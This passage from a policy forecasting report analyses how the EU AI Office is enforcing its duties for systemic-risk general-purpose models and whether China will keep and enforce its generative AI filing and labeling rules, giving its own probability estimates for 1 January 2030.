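- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, particularly against people or AI systems trying to steal a model;
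- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

These questions closely match Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, confirms that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about that article. The requests are therefore evidence that the office is enforcing the systemic-risk duties as well as the lighter rules for all general-purpose models.

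The Commission did not name the companies that received the information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. But Euractiv links that figure to questions about copyright, which the office sent to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored earlier informal questions. The number of companies that received the safety questions could be much smaller.

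Virkkunen said some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but not every provider had, because the office had been in close contact with some of them for months. A company that received no request may therefore have been cooperating. Because only some companies received requests, outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic had to answer formal questions.

According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request to a company that ignored the first, and could fine the company only if it failed to answer the second.

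The requests could lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. By early December there appeared to be no public reports that the Commission had opened such an investigation, evaluated a model with its new powers or fined a developer under the model rules.

That is slightly slower than early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, whose duties began for the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December. To match that pace, the AI Office would have had to open its first case by late November. But a few months' difference would hardly matter by 2030.

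### The AI Office's staff

A small team can send questionnaires, but testing a frontier model or defending a fine in court takes many more people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 145 staff in the whole office, split into six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

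News reports differ on whether the office will get more staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed those posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Under the omnibus, the Commission must give the office adequate resources, but this duty is also subject to the budget, so the resources aren't guaranteed.

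Outside estimates of how many staff the office needs are much higher. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). That is two to four times the current number, depending on whether the compliance team is counted. A member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act called for more than 200 staff in two of the office's units in an article in the European Business Review.

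The office can also get help from outside experts and whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, and a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. The panel could matter most because its alert about a dangerous model can justify an evaluation.

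Unless the Commission hires many more people, the office will probably rely on requests and dialogue and bring very few large cases. That would pass the basic enforcement test but might fail the stricter one.

### The response to the OpenAI incident

OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, 12 days before the Commission's powers began. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, told Soares that Europe had answered with "silence".

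Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament and one of its lead negotiators on the AI Act, made a more specific complaint. According to 高, he said the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If he was right, the Act's incident-reporting duty failed its first major test.

But Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the company published its blog post first. The Commission has not publicly clarified this. The Star reports that when reporters asked about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, Regnier said the Commission took them very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but he gave no details.

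If OpenAI did notify the EU, that counts in favor of the European rules, because California said the same attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The EU's law is stronger for this kind of incident, but California has so far been the more visible enforcer, having sued OpenAI.

The office's slow start is understandable because it had no formal powers in July. It has been silent since then, and the reason is less clear. Officials may be gathering evidence for a case, or they may be satisfied with what OpenAI told them in private. Whether OpenAI reported the attack in time would be a good subject for a first case, because the office could decide it mostly from dates and documents, without testing a model.

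### What the companies want

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code of Practice, according to Soares. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter covers the systemic-risk duties, so xAI's refusal to sign the rest matters little here.

Meta is the main company that has refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way. Christoph points out that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers. Meta is therefore an obvious candidate for the first investigation.

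Google signed the Code while warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. But the companies that signed have already built the testing and reporting systems that the Code requires, and they use many of the same documents for California. They are likely to lobby mainly for a softer Code and lenient enforcement, because they would gain more from those than from repealing Article 55.

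### Three expectations about the EU's rules

The omnibus is evidence for the view that the EU will keep weakening its digital laws. In autumn 2025, CFG described how industry and national governments were demanding deregulation in the name of "simplification" while the usual coalitions in the Parliament were breaking up. Less than a year later, lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. Scholars warned on Verfassungsblog that omnibuses could become a routine shortcut, and if they are right, a second one is likely.

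The weakness of this view is that the same forces were present during the omnibus negotiations, which left the model duties unchanged. CFG was also writing about digital enforcement in general, and its evidence that pressure affects the choice of cases is stronger than its evidence that lawmakers want to remove these particular rules.

The EU's duties for systemic-risk models seem likely to last because they apply to few companies, do not need national authorities and address risks that politicians can now see in the news. Christoph noted in May 2026 that the proposed delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and the final text did not affect them either. When enforcement began, the Commission said the rules covered risks that had "recently drawn public attention", including AI acting outside human control. Commissioners would find it awkward to propose repeal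 so soon after saying that.

Others worry that the rules will remain law but officials will barely use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months, a period that ends in early February 2027, to "set the tone for years". Christoph is also concerned that companies could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains no useful information about safety for officials.

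The August 2026 requests are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, because the office acted three weeks after getting its powers and asked about specific risks. But sending questions is the easiest thing it can do. If no investigation or binding commitment has followed by the end of 2027, Touzet's concern will look justified.

The second view is the most convincing on whether the duties will stay in force. The third is a better guide to how the Commission will use them, because people who expect the rules to exist only on paper are mostly concerned with fines, evaluations and orders, rather than letters.

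### Four scenarios for 1 January 2030

There is a 7% chance that a new law, a trade deal or a court ruling will end the duties by 2030. That is about 2.4% a year, near the middle of the 1–4% yearly range for EU duties that already apply. There is another 5% chance that the duties will stay in force but be changed to exempt most leading developers or make the fines trivial. That leaves an 88% chance that the duties will be in force with their substance intact.

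If they are, the chance that the Commission publicly uses a formal power in 2028 or 2029 is about 92%. One announced round of information requests would be enough. Multiplying 88% by 92% gives 81%. All the figures in the table are this report's own estimates.

| Scenario | Position on 1 January 2030 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and enforced | Duties intact; at least one public use of formal powers since January 2028 | 81% | 65–90% |
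| Kept but thinned | Duties in force, but they miss most leading developers or carry trivial fines | 5% | 2–12% |
| Kept but dormant | Duties intact, but no public use of formal powers since January 2028 | 7% | 3–18% |
| Suspended or repealed | Duties no longer apply | 7% | 3–12% |

The 7% in the last row includes about 2 percentage points for cases where a new law imposes broadly the same duties. The chance that either the original duties or a replacement binds developers is therefore about 95%.

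The stricter enforcement test is met if the Commission imposes a fine, orders a change or makes a commitment legally binding. If the duties are intact, the chance of at least one of these in 2028 or 2029 is about 55%. If enforcement moves at the pace of the Digital Services Act, the first fine would come in November 2028, but the AI Office is small, most developers have signed the Code and the US government would object to a large fine. The overall chance is about 48%, with a range of 30% to 65%.

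A formal investigation of a leading developer before the end of 2027 would raise that 48% to about 60%, because the Commission would have time to finish the case. A Commission proposal to postpone Article 55 would raise the chance of suspension or repeal from 7% to at least 50%, because lawmakers approved the last two delays quickly.

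## Whether China will keep and enforce its filing and labeling rules

China is unlikely to repeal its filing and labeling rules outright, since the authorities have added to them every year. It is harder to forecast whether today's texts will still be in force in 2030, because Beijing could move the same duties into a new measure or a national AI law. It is also uncertain how evenly officials will enforce the duties.

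Figures from Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, show that China rarely repeals regulations without replacing them. The news site Huanqiu reported in 2026 that the government had reviewed all of its 600-odd State Council regulations and, in seven batches, amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28. If those repeals took five years and all came from the 600, the yearly rate would be just under 1%. Some of the 28 were probably replaced, so the rate of repeal without replacement would be lower.

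### Who can rewrite the rules

The filing and labeling rules are ministry rules, the lowest of three levels of national rule-making. The CAC and the ministries that co-signed each rule can amend or replace it without a legislative vote. The State Council, China's cabinet, can annul a ministry rule or issue a regulation that outranks it. The National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee pass laws, which outrank both ministry rules and State Council regulations.

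The CAC can also move fastest. It published a draft of the Interim Measures on generative AI in April 2023 and finalized them within three months (Zhang 2024, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). A replacement that the CAC proposed as late as summer 2029 could therefore be in force by 1 January 2030.

A law takes longer. China's three main data laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, took about 13 to 23 months from first reading to taking effect. To take effect by 2030, an AI law would need its first reading by about the end of 2028 at the fastest pace, or by early 2028 at the slowest, just before the current NPC's term ends that March.

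### What Beijing has announced up to 2030

The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan lists 34 bills for deliberation, and none is an AI law. The plan lists "healthy development of artificial intelligence" in a lower category of preparatory projects, which the committee will take up "as circumstances permit".

The State Council's plan, published the same day in May, sounds more urgent. In it, the council promises to speed up comprehensive AI legislation and rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, also said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the business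 magazine Caixin.

There is some reason to doubt these promises. The State Council had already listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the government has still not published an official draft. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* reports that observers once expected the law in 2024 and that China instead produced a patchwork of sector rules and standards.

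The five-year plan for 2026–2030 emphasizes using AI more than restricting it. NDRC officials said in November that they would deepen the "AI Plus" program, which spreads AI across industries, throughout the plan period (China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026)). The program aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and the newest smart devices by 2030, according to a legal guide by Chambers. But the city of Chongqing, whose plan follows the national one, also aims to basically complete its AI safety and supervision system by 2030 (重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026)).

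The CAC seems content with its current approach. In June its legal bureau published a defense of the newest rules, and Trivium China's *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (2026) cites that defense as further confirmation that the agency prefers short, targeted measures to a single large law.

### What a national AI law would do to the existing rules

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, told Legal Daily in July that algorithm filing and safety assessment should move from ministry rules to a higher legal level "at an appropriate time". He listed this among the priorities for the next three to five years, a period that ends between mid-2029 and mid-2031. He argued that the change would give filing more authority, so his proposal would replace the current rules but strengthen the filing system.

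But Zhi ranked the supply of data, algorithms and computing power first, and he said that legislation should give prominence to encouraging innovation. A law with those priorities might mention filing in a single article and leave the details to the CAC. The existing measures could then stay in force, as the State Council's internet-service rules of 2000 did after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017.

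Cities and provinces are also experimenting with their own AI laws, which the state-run magazine Liaowang described in October as pathfinders for national safety rules. These local laws could supply ideas for a national law, but a city cannot exempt its companies from a national filing duty.

A national AI law or a State Council regulation on AI has about a 45% chance of taking effect before the test date. If one does, there is perhaps a 35% chance that the Interim Measures will no longer be in force by then. That chance is not higher because Chinese ministries often take a year or more to bring their own rules into line with a new law.

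### How filing has changed since 2022

Most changes have widened the system. The table gives the main ones; the dates are when each took effect.

| Date | Change | Effect on the duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithm provisions create the filing system | Starting point |
| January 2023 | Deep synthesis provisions cover AI-made media and the companies that supply the technology | Widened |
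| August 2023 | Interim Measures cover generative AI services for the public | Widened, though less than the April draft proposed |
| By the end of 2024 | Apps built on a model that already has a filing can register locally | Narrowed for each app |
| 2025 | Facial recognition gets its own filing system | Widened, separately |
| September 2025 | Labeling measures set one system for text, images, audio and video | Widened, and partly merged with filing |
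| November 2025 | A national standard restates the safety requirements for generative AI | More detail, same duty |
| January 2026 | The amended Cybersecurity Law includes its first article on AI | No new filing duty |
| March 2026 | Trial measures require ethics reviews | Widened, separately |
| July 2026 | Interim measures cover human-like companion services | Widened |

The local registration system is the main concession to industry. A company that calls an existing model through an API doesn't have to repeat the full national filing. Instead, it registers with the local internet regulator and displays the name and number of the underlying model. This saves work for small companies, but it gives officials a list of hundreds of apps they might otherwise have struggled to find.

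Neither the Cybersecurity Law's new article nor the ethics measures replace filing. According to Legal 500, the article directs the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention but sets no detailed duties for companies. It still gives the CAC's rules a firmer basis in statute. The same amendment raised the law's maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and authorities punish many breaches of the AI rules under that law.

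The CAC extended the system with the July 2026 measures, which cover services that imitate a person to provide sustained emotional interaction. The University of Cologne's law blog calls this scope narrow. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI and guard against emotional dependence. By the end of October, one such service had completed a filing through the generative AI procedure set up in 2023.

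The filing system now also covers generative AI that runs on phones. In September the CAC published separate filing details for three such services (第一财经's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026), a bulletin from the business news outlet Yicai). In November Apple extended its filing for Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

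The more procedures depend on the 2023 measures, the more gaps abolishing them would leave. But rewriting them becomes more attractive, because a company that offers a companion app for phones may now have to read five or six overlapping documents. The CAC has proposed rules for digital humans (computer-generated presenters and characters), which would add another.

### What the filing numbers show

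The CAC (国家网信办) published its first list of filed algorithms, with 30 entries, in August 2022. Its notices on generative AI give running totals, most recently in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By June 30, 2026, 988 generative AI services had completed filing (第一财经, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026), and another 124 did so in July and August (第一财经, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026).

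| Period in 2026 | New filings | New local registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

At the end of 2024 the totals were 302 filings and 105 registrations. In the 22 months since, filings have quadrupled and registrations have risen ninefold. The system is clearly active, with about 30% of all filings since 2023 made in the six months to October 2026. New filings have risen only slowly, while registrations more than tripled between early summer and autumn. Most of the growth is now in registrations, the lighter procedure.

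These figures don't show how strict the CAC is, because a regulator that approved nearly everything would also report more than 60 filings a month. The notices omit how many applicants officials rejected, how many gave up and how long approval took. The totals are also cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed.

A sudden end to China's filing requirement would have few supporters among the companies and officials involved. Over a thousand services now display a filing number, and the companies behind them have already paid for their safety assessments, so they have some interest in keeping out rivals that have not. Regional offices also have staff whose job is to process the filings.

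### Enforcement by campaign

Chinese regulators often enforce rules in campaigns. They announce targets, act through many offices at once for a few months, and then publish totals, after which activity falls. The CAC runs a yearly series of campaigns on internet content, called Qinglang ("clear and bright").

Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store just before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This was the first large removal of AI services, and Zhang says regulators ordered it. Earlier that year, officials had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms.

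In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, including services without a filing and content without labels. That June it reported that in the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a correction order to removal, and the totals combine filing failures with fraud, pornography and other violations.

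The labeling measures took effect that September. Late in the year, Shanghai's internet regulator carried out special enforcement actions on generative AI, according to *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird. In April 2026 the CAC launched another national campaign. Its targets included missing filings, weak security review, poor control of training data and missing labels, according to Legal 500. In June the agency opened a public platform for complaints about AI violations. Legal 500 describes this as a shift from writing rules to supervising companies.

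The complaint platform may matter more than either campaign, because campaigns depend on what leaders in Beijing choose to emphasize that year. Complaints arrive all the time, and a local office that ignores them risks criticism from higher officials.

Because enforcement comes in bursts, a longer window is more likely to include some. Suppose that campaigns covering filing or labels began at random, once a year on average. There would be about a 37% chance of no campaign in a given year, but only about a 14% chance of none in two years. The actual chance of a two-year gap is lower, because the CAC plans its campaigns annually and local offices act in between. If the rules are intact, there is about a 93% chance that authorities publicly enforce filing in 2028 or 2029, and about a 94% chance that they do so for labeling.

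A forecast question should count a CAC campaign as enforcement only if at least one reported case, or one category in the totals, concerns a missing filing or label. A notice that the CAC had removed a million harmful items would not show that it had enforced the labeling measures.

The timing of a campaign can also make the test's result misleading. If the CAC ran an intense campaign in late 2027 and then relaxed enforcement for two years, the rules would fail the test on 1 January 2030, although companies might still be complying out of fear of the next campaign. The rules would pass if the CAC ran a brief campaign in January 2028, even if it then did nothing for almost two years.

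### Zhang's account of regulatory swings

Angela Zhang, a law professor, has developed the best-known explanation of why Chinese technology regulation alternates between neglect and severity. Her "dynamic pyramid model" is based on the incentives of the main players, according to *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix, 2024). Top leaders set the direction, agencies interpret it and companies adapt. While leaders want growth, agencies have little reason to punish successful companies, and problems build up. Once leaders signal alarm, agencies compete to show loyalty and go too far. The economic damage then leads to a retreat.

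Zhang's main example is the 2020–2022 crackdown on internet companies. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing, and in 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). Zhang writes that Beijing launched cases and imposed sanctions with unprecedented speed, which unnerved investors and deterred new companies. By 2023 a weak economy had pushed the government back toward looser regulation.

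In her 2024 paper, Zhang applies the argument to AI and concludes that Beijing is not strongly committed to strict regulation. The state is a policymaker, an investor, a supplier of data and a customer in the AI industry, so it would itself lose out if it restrained the industry. American export controls on chips have made that loss seem larger. She argues that the Interim Measures offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for growth. According to a summary from the University of Cologne, the danger is that top policymakers may learn of serious harms too late to reverse them.

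Events since then support her view of the state's interests. The NDRC, citing outside estimates, expects about 4 trillion yuan (roughly $560 billion) of new direct investment in the national computing network between 2026 and 2030 (信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a Hong Kong newspaper report). There also appear to be no reports of a leading AI developer receiving a fine on the scale of Alibaba's over filing or labels. The published campaign figures mostly cover apps and accounts, and suggest that most enforcement falls on small operators.

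The swings are less visible in the rules themselves. The algorithm provisions date from the end of the crackdown, but the CAC kept them through the easing that followed and built the generative AI system on them. It ran national AI campaigns in both 2025 and 2026, while officials were still saying the economy faced difficulties. If the CAC were more lenient about filing in hard times, it should have been approving exemptions in those years, but apart from local registration it did the opposite.

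Zhang gives a reason for this in her own paper. She identifies fear of losing control over public discourse as the main driver of China's AI rules, and notes that the security assessment amounts to a license that no other country then required. A government can enforce antitrust and data-collection rules loosely for a few years at little political risk, but it would find it much harder to let millions of people use chatbots whose political answers nobody had checked.

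A second, weaker objection is that her examples of swings come from a period when regulators had few specific rules and had to improvise. AI companies now face many detailed requirements, so officials have less need for sudden, dramatic action. But Chinese private tutoring companies also had detailed rules in 2021, and the government still banned most of their business within months.

Zhang's model is probably better at predicting how hard officials will press leading companies than whether the filing and labeling duties will exist. A swing toward severity would probably replace those duties with stricter ones, while a swing toward leniency would bring faster approvals and fewer penalties. If the rules are intact, there is perhaps a 40% chance that one of the five most widely used AI services receives a public penalty, suspension or correction order over filing or labels in 2028 or 2029.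 This stricter test is the fairest comparison with fines on frontier developers in Europe or California, because a warning to an obscure app would be weak evidence of how China treats its leading companies.

### What other analysts expect

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described China's approach in 2023 as targeted and iterative, and Zhang cites Sheehan's view that the United States could learn from it. In his account, regulators write a narrow rule, learn from it and reuse parts of it in the next. The rules issued since 2022 fit this pattern well, which implies that their texts will change more than the regulatory tools they use.

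In an account closer to Zhang's, Sheehan and his colleague Scott Singer argued in July 2025 that China's leaders tighten control over AI when they feel confident about the country's technology and economy, and loosen it when they feel the country is behind. Chinese models were strong, which favored tightening, but the economy was weak, which favored loosening, so Sheehan and Singer described policy as at a crossroads. The 2026 record of more filings and lighter procedures might reflect a compromise between tightening and loosening.

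Lawyers who advise companies mostly expect more rules. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees the developments of July 2026 as a shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based requirements. Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, describes rapid progress on AI governance but also simpler compliance for small companies that handle personal data. Law firms benefit when clients believe compliance is getting more complicated, but the list of measures supports their view here.

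On 26 November the National Data Administration released draft guidelines on adapting data rules to help AI innovation, an early sign of relief for industry. The guidelines still forbid AI companies to infringe on privacy, trade secrets or copyright. Easier access to training data would remove one of the main burdens of the safety assessment but leave the duty to file in place. Relief is more likely to take that form than an exemption from filing.

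### If the rules last but stay focused on content

China's filing system might run smoothly in 2030, with thousands of services on its lists, and still do almost nothing to prevent an AI system from helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A correct forecast that the rules will last could therefore mislead readers about how much they reduce these risks.

The filing system covers services before they reach the public, and most of the risks it screens for concern what a service tells its users. A laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally for years without filing. Labels help people recognize synthetic media, but they don't stop a model from attacking a computer network. The 2026 rules on AI companions address emotional dependence, which is a real harm but far from a catastrophic risk.

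Other parts of Chinese policy come closer. The trial ethics measures allow for outside expert review of highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. The AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons-related knowledge, but it isn't binding. The safety standards for the whole AI life cycle that Wang announced in November may be more significant. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest that draws on Bloomberg, describes the plan as among the most comprehensive efforts to address AI escaping human control, but gives no timetable.

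Whether China issues those standards as mandatory ("GB") or recommended ("GB/T") will be an early clue. Companies often follow recommended standards because regulators refer to them, but a GB standard on dangerous capabilities would create a legal duty. Its scope would matter just as much. A standard that applied during development, including to models that a company only uses in-house, would cover activity that the 2023 Interim Measures deliberately excluded.

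Stronger evidence of a change would be the CAC refusing or suspending a filing because a model could assist a cyberattack, or requiring developers to report a loss of control within a fixed number of hours. A new filing form with more questions about political content would not be.

There is about a 40% chance (range 20% to 60%) that by 1 January 2030 China will have a binding duty in force to test for or control catastrophic risks in its most capable models. Most of that probability comes from a new law or mandatory standard that would add to the filing rules, so knowing whether those rules survive would help little in predicting whether China adopts such a duty.

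### Estimates for 1 January 2030

This report forecasts filing and labeling separately because the labeling measures are newer and would be easier to leave unchanged when China passes a national law. The filing column covers generative AI filing under the 2023 Interim Measures. All figures are this report's own estimates, with ranges in brackets.

| Scenario | Position on 1 January 2030 | Filing | Labeling |
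|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and enforced | Original rule intact, with public enforcement since January 2028 | 62% (45–75%) | 77% (62–88%) |
| Absorbed | A law, regulation or new ministry rule imposes broadly the same duties | 26% (14–42%) | 13% (6–25%) |
| Relaxed for industry | The duties have ended, or no longer bind most leading services | 7% (3–14%) | 5% (2–11%) |
| Dormant | Original rule intact, but no public enforcement since January 2028 | 5% (2–12%) | 5% (2–12%) |

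The 26% for filing is the sum of two probabilities. A 45% chance of a national law or regulation, multiplied by a 35% chance that it displaces the Interim Measures in time, gives about 16%. If the measures are not displaced this way, there is about a 12% chance that the CAC rewrites them on its own, which adds 10 points. For labeling, the chance that a new law or regulation displaces the rules in time is 15% instead of 35%, and the chance that the CAC rewrites them on its own is 7% instead of 12%.

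About 3 of the 7 percentage points for relaxed filing cover cases where the text would still be in force but would exempt most leading services. The original Interim Measures therefore have about a 70% chance of being in force, and there is about a 96% chance that either they or a replacement will be. For the labeling rules, the corresponding figures are about 84% and 97%. The 2022 algorithm provisions have perhaps an 80% chance of surviving in their original form. They also cover recommendation feeds, which an AI law might leave out.

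Without public figures on refused filings, nobody outside the government can tell whether filing is a real barrier or a formality for companies with good lawyers. Regulators also often summon large companies for private talks, and outsiders may never learn that a company changed its product as a result. The 35% chance that the AI law will displace these rules is a guess based on how Chinese ministries have handled earlier laws, because there is no official draft of the law.

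If the Standing Committee's plan for 2027 schedules an AI law for a first reading, the chance that filing is absorbed should rise to about 35%. A published draft with its own filing chapter would raise it above 50%. If Beijing has published no draft by the end of 2028, the chance should fall to around 12%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the CAC revises its own measures.
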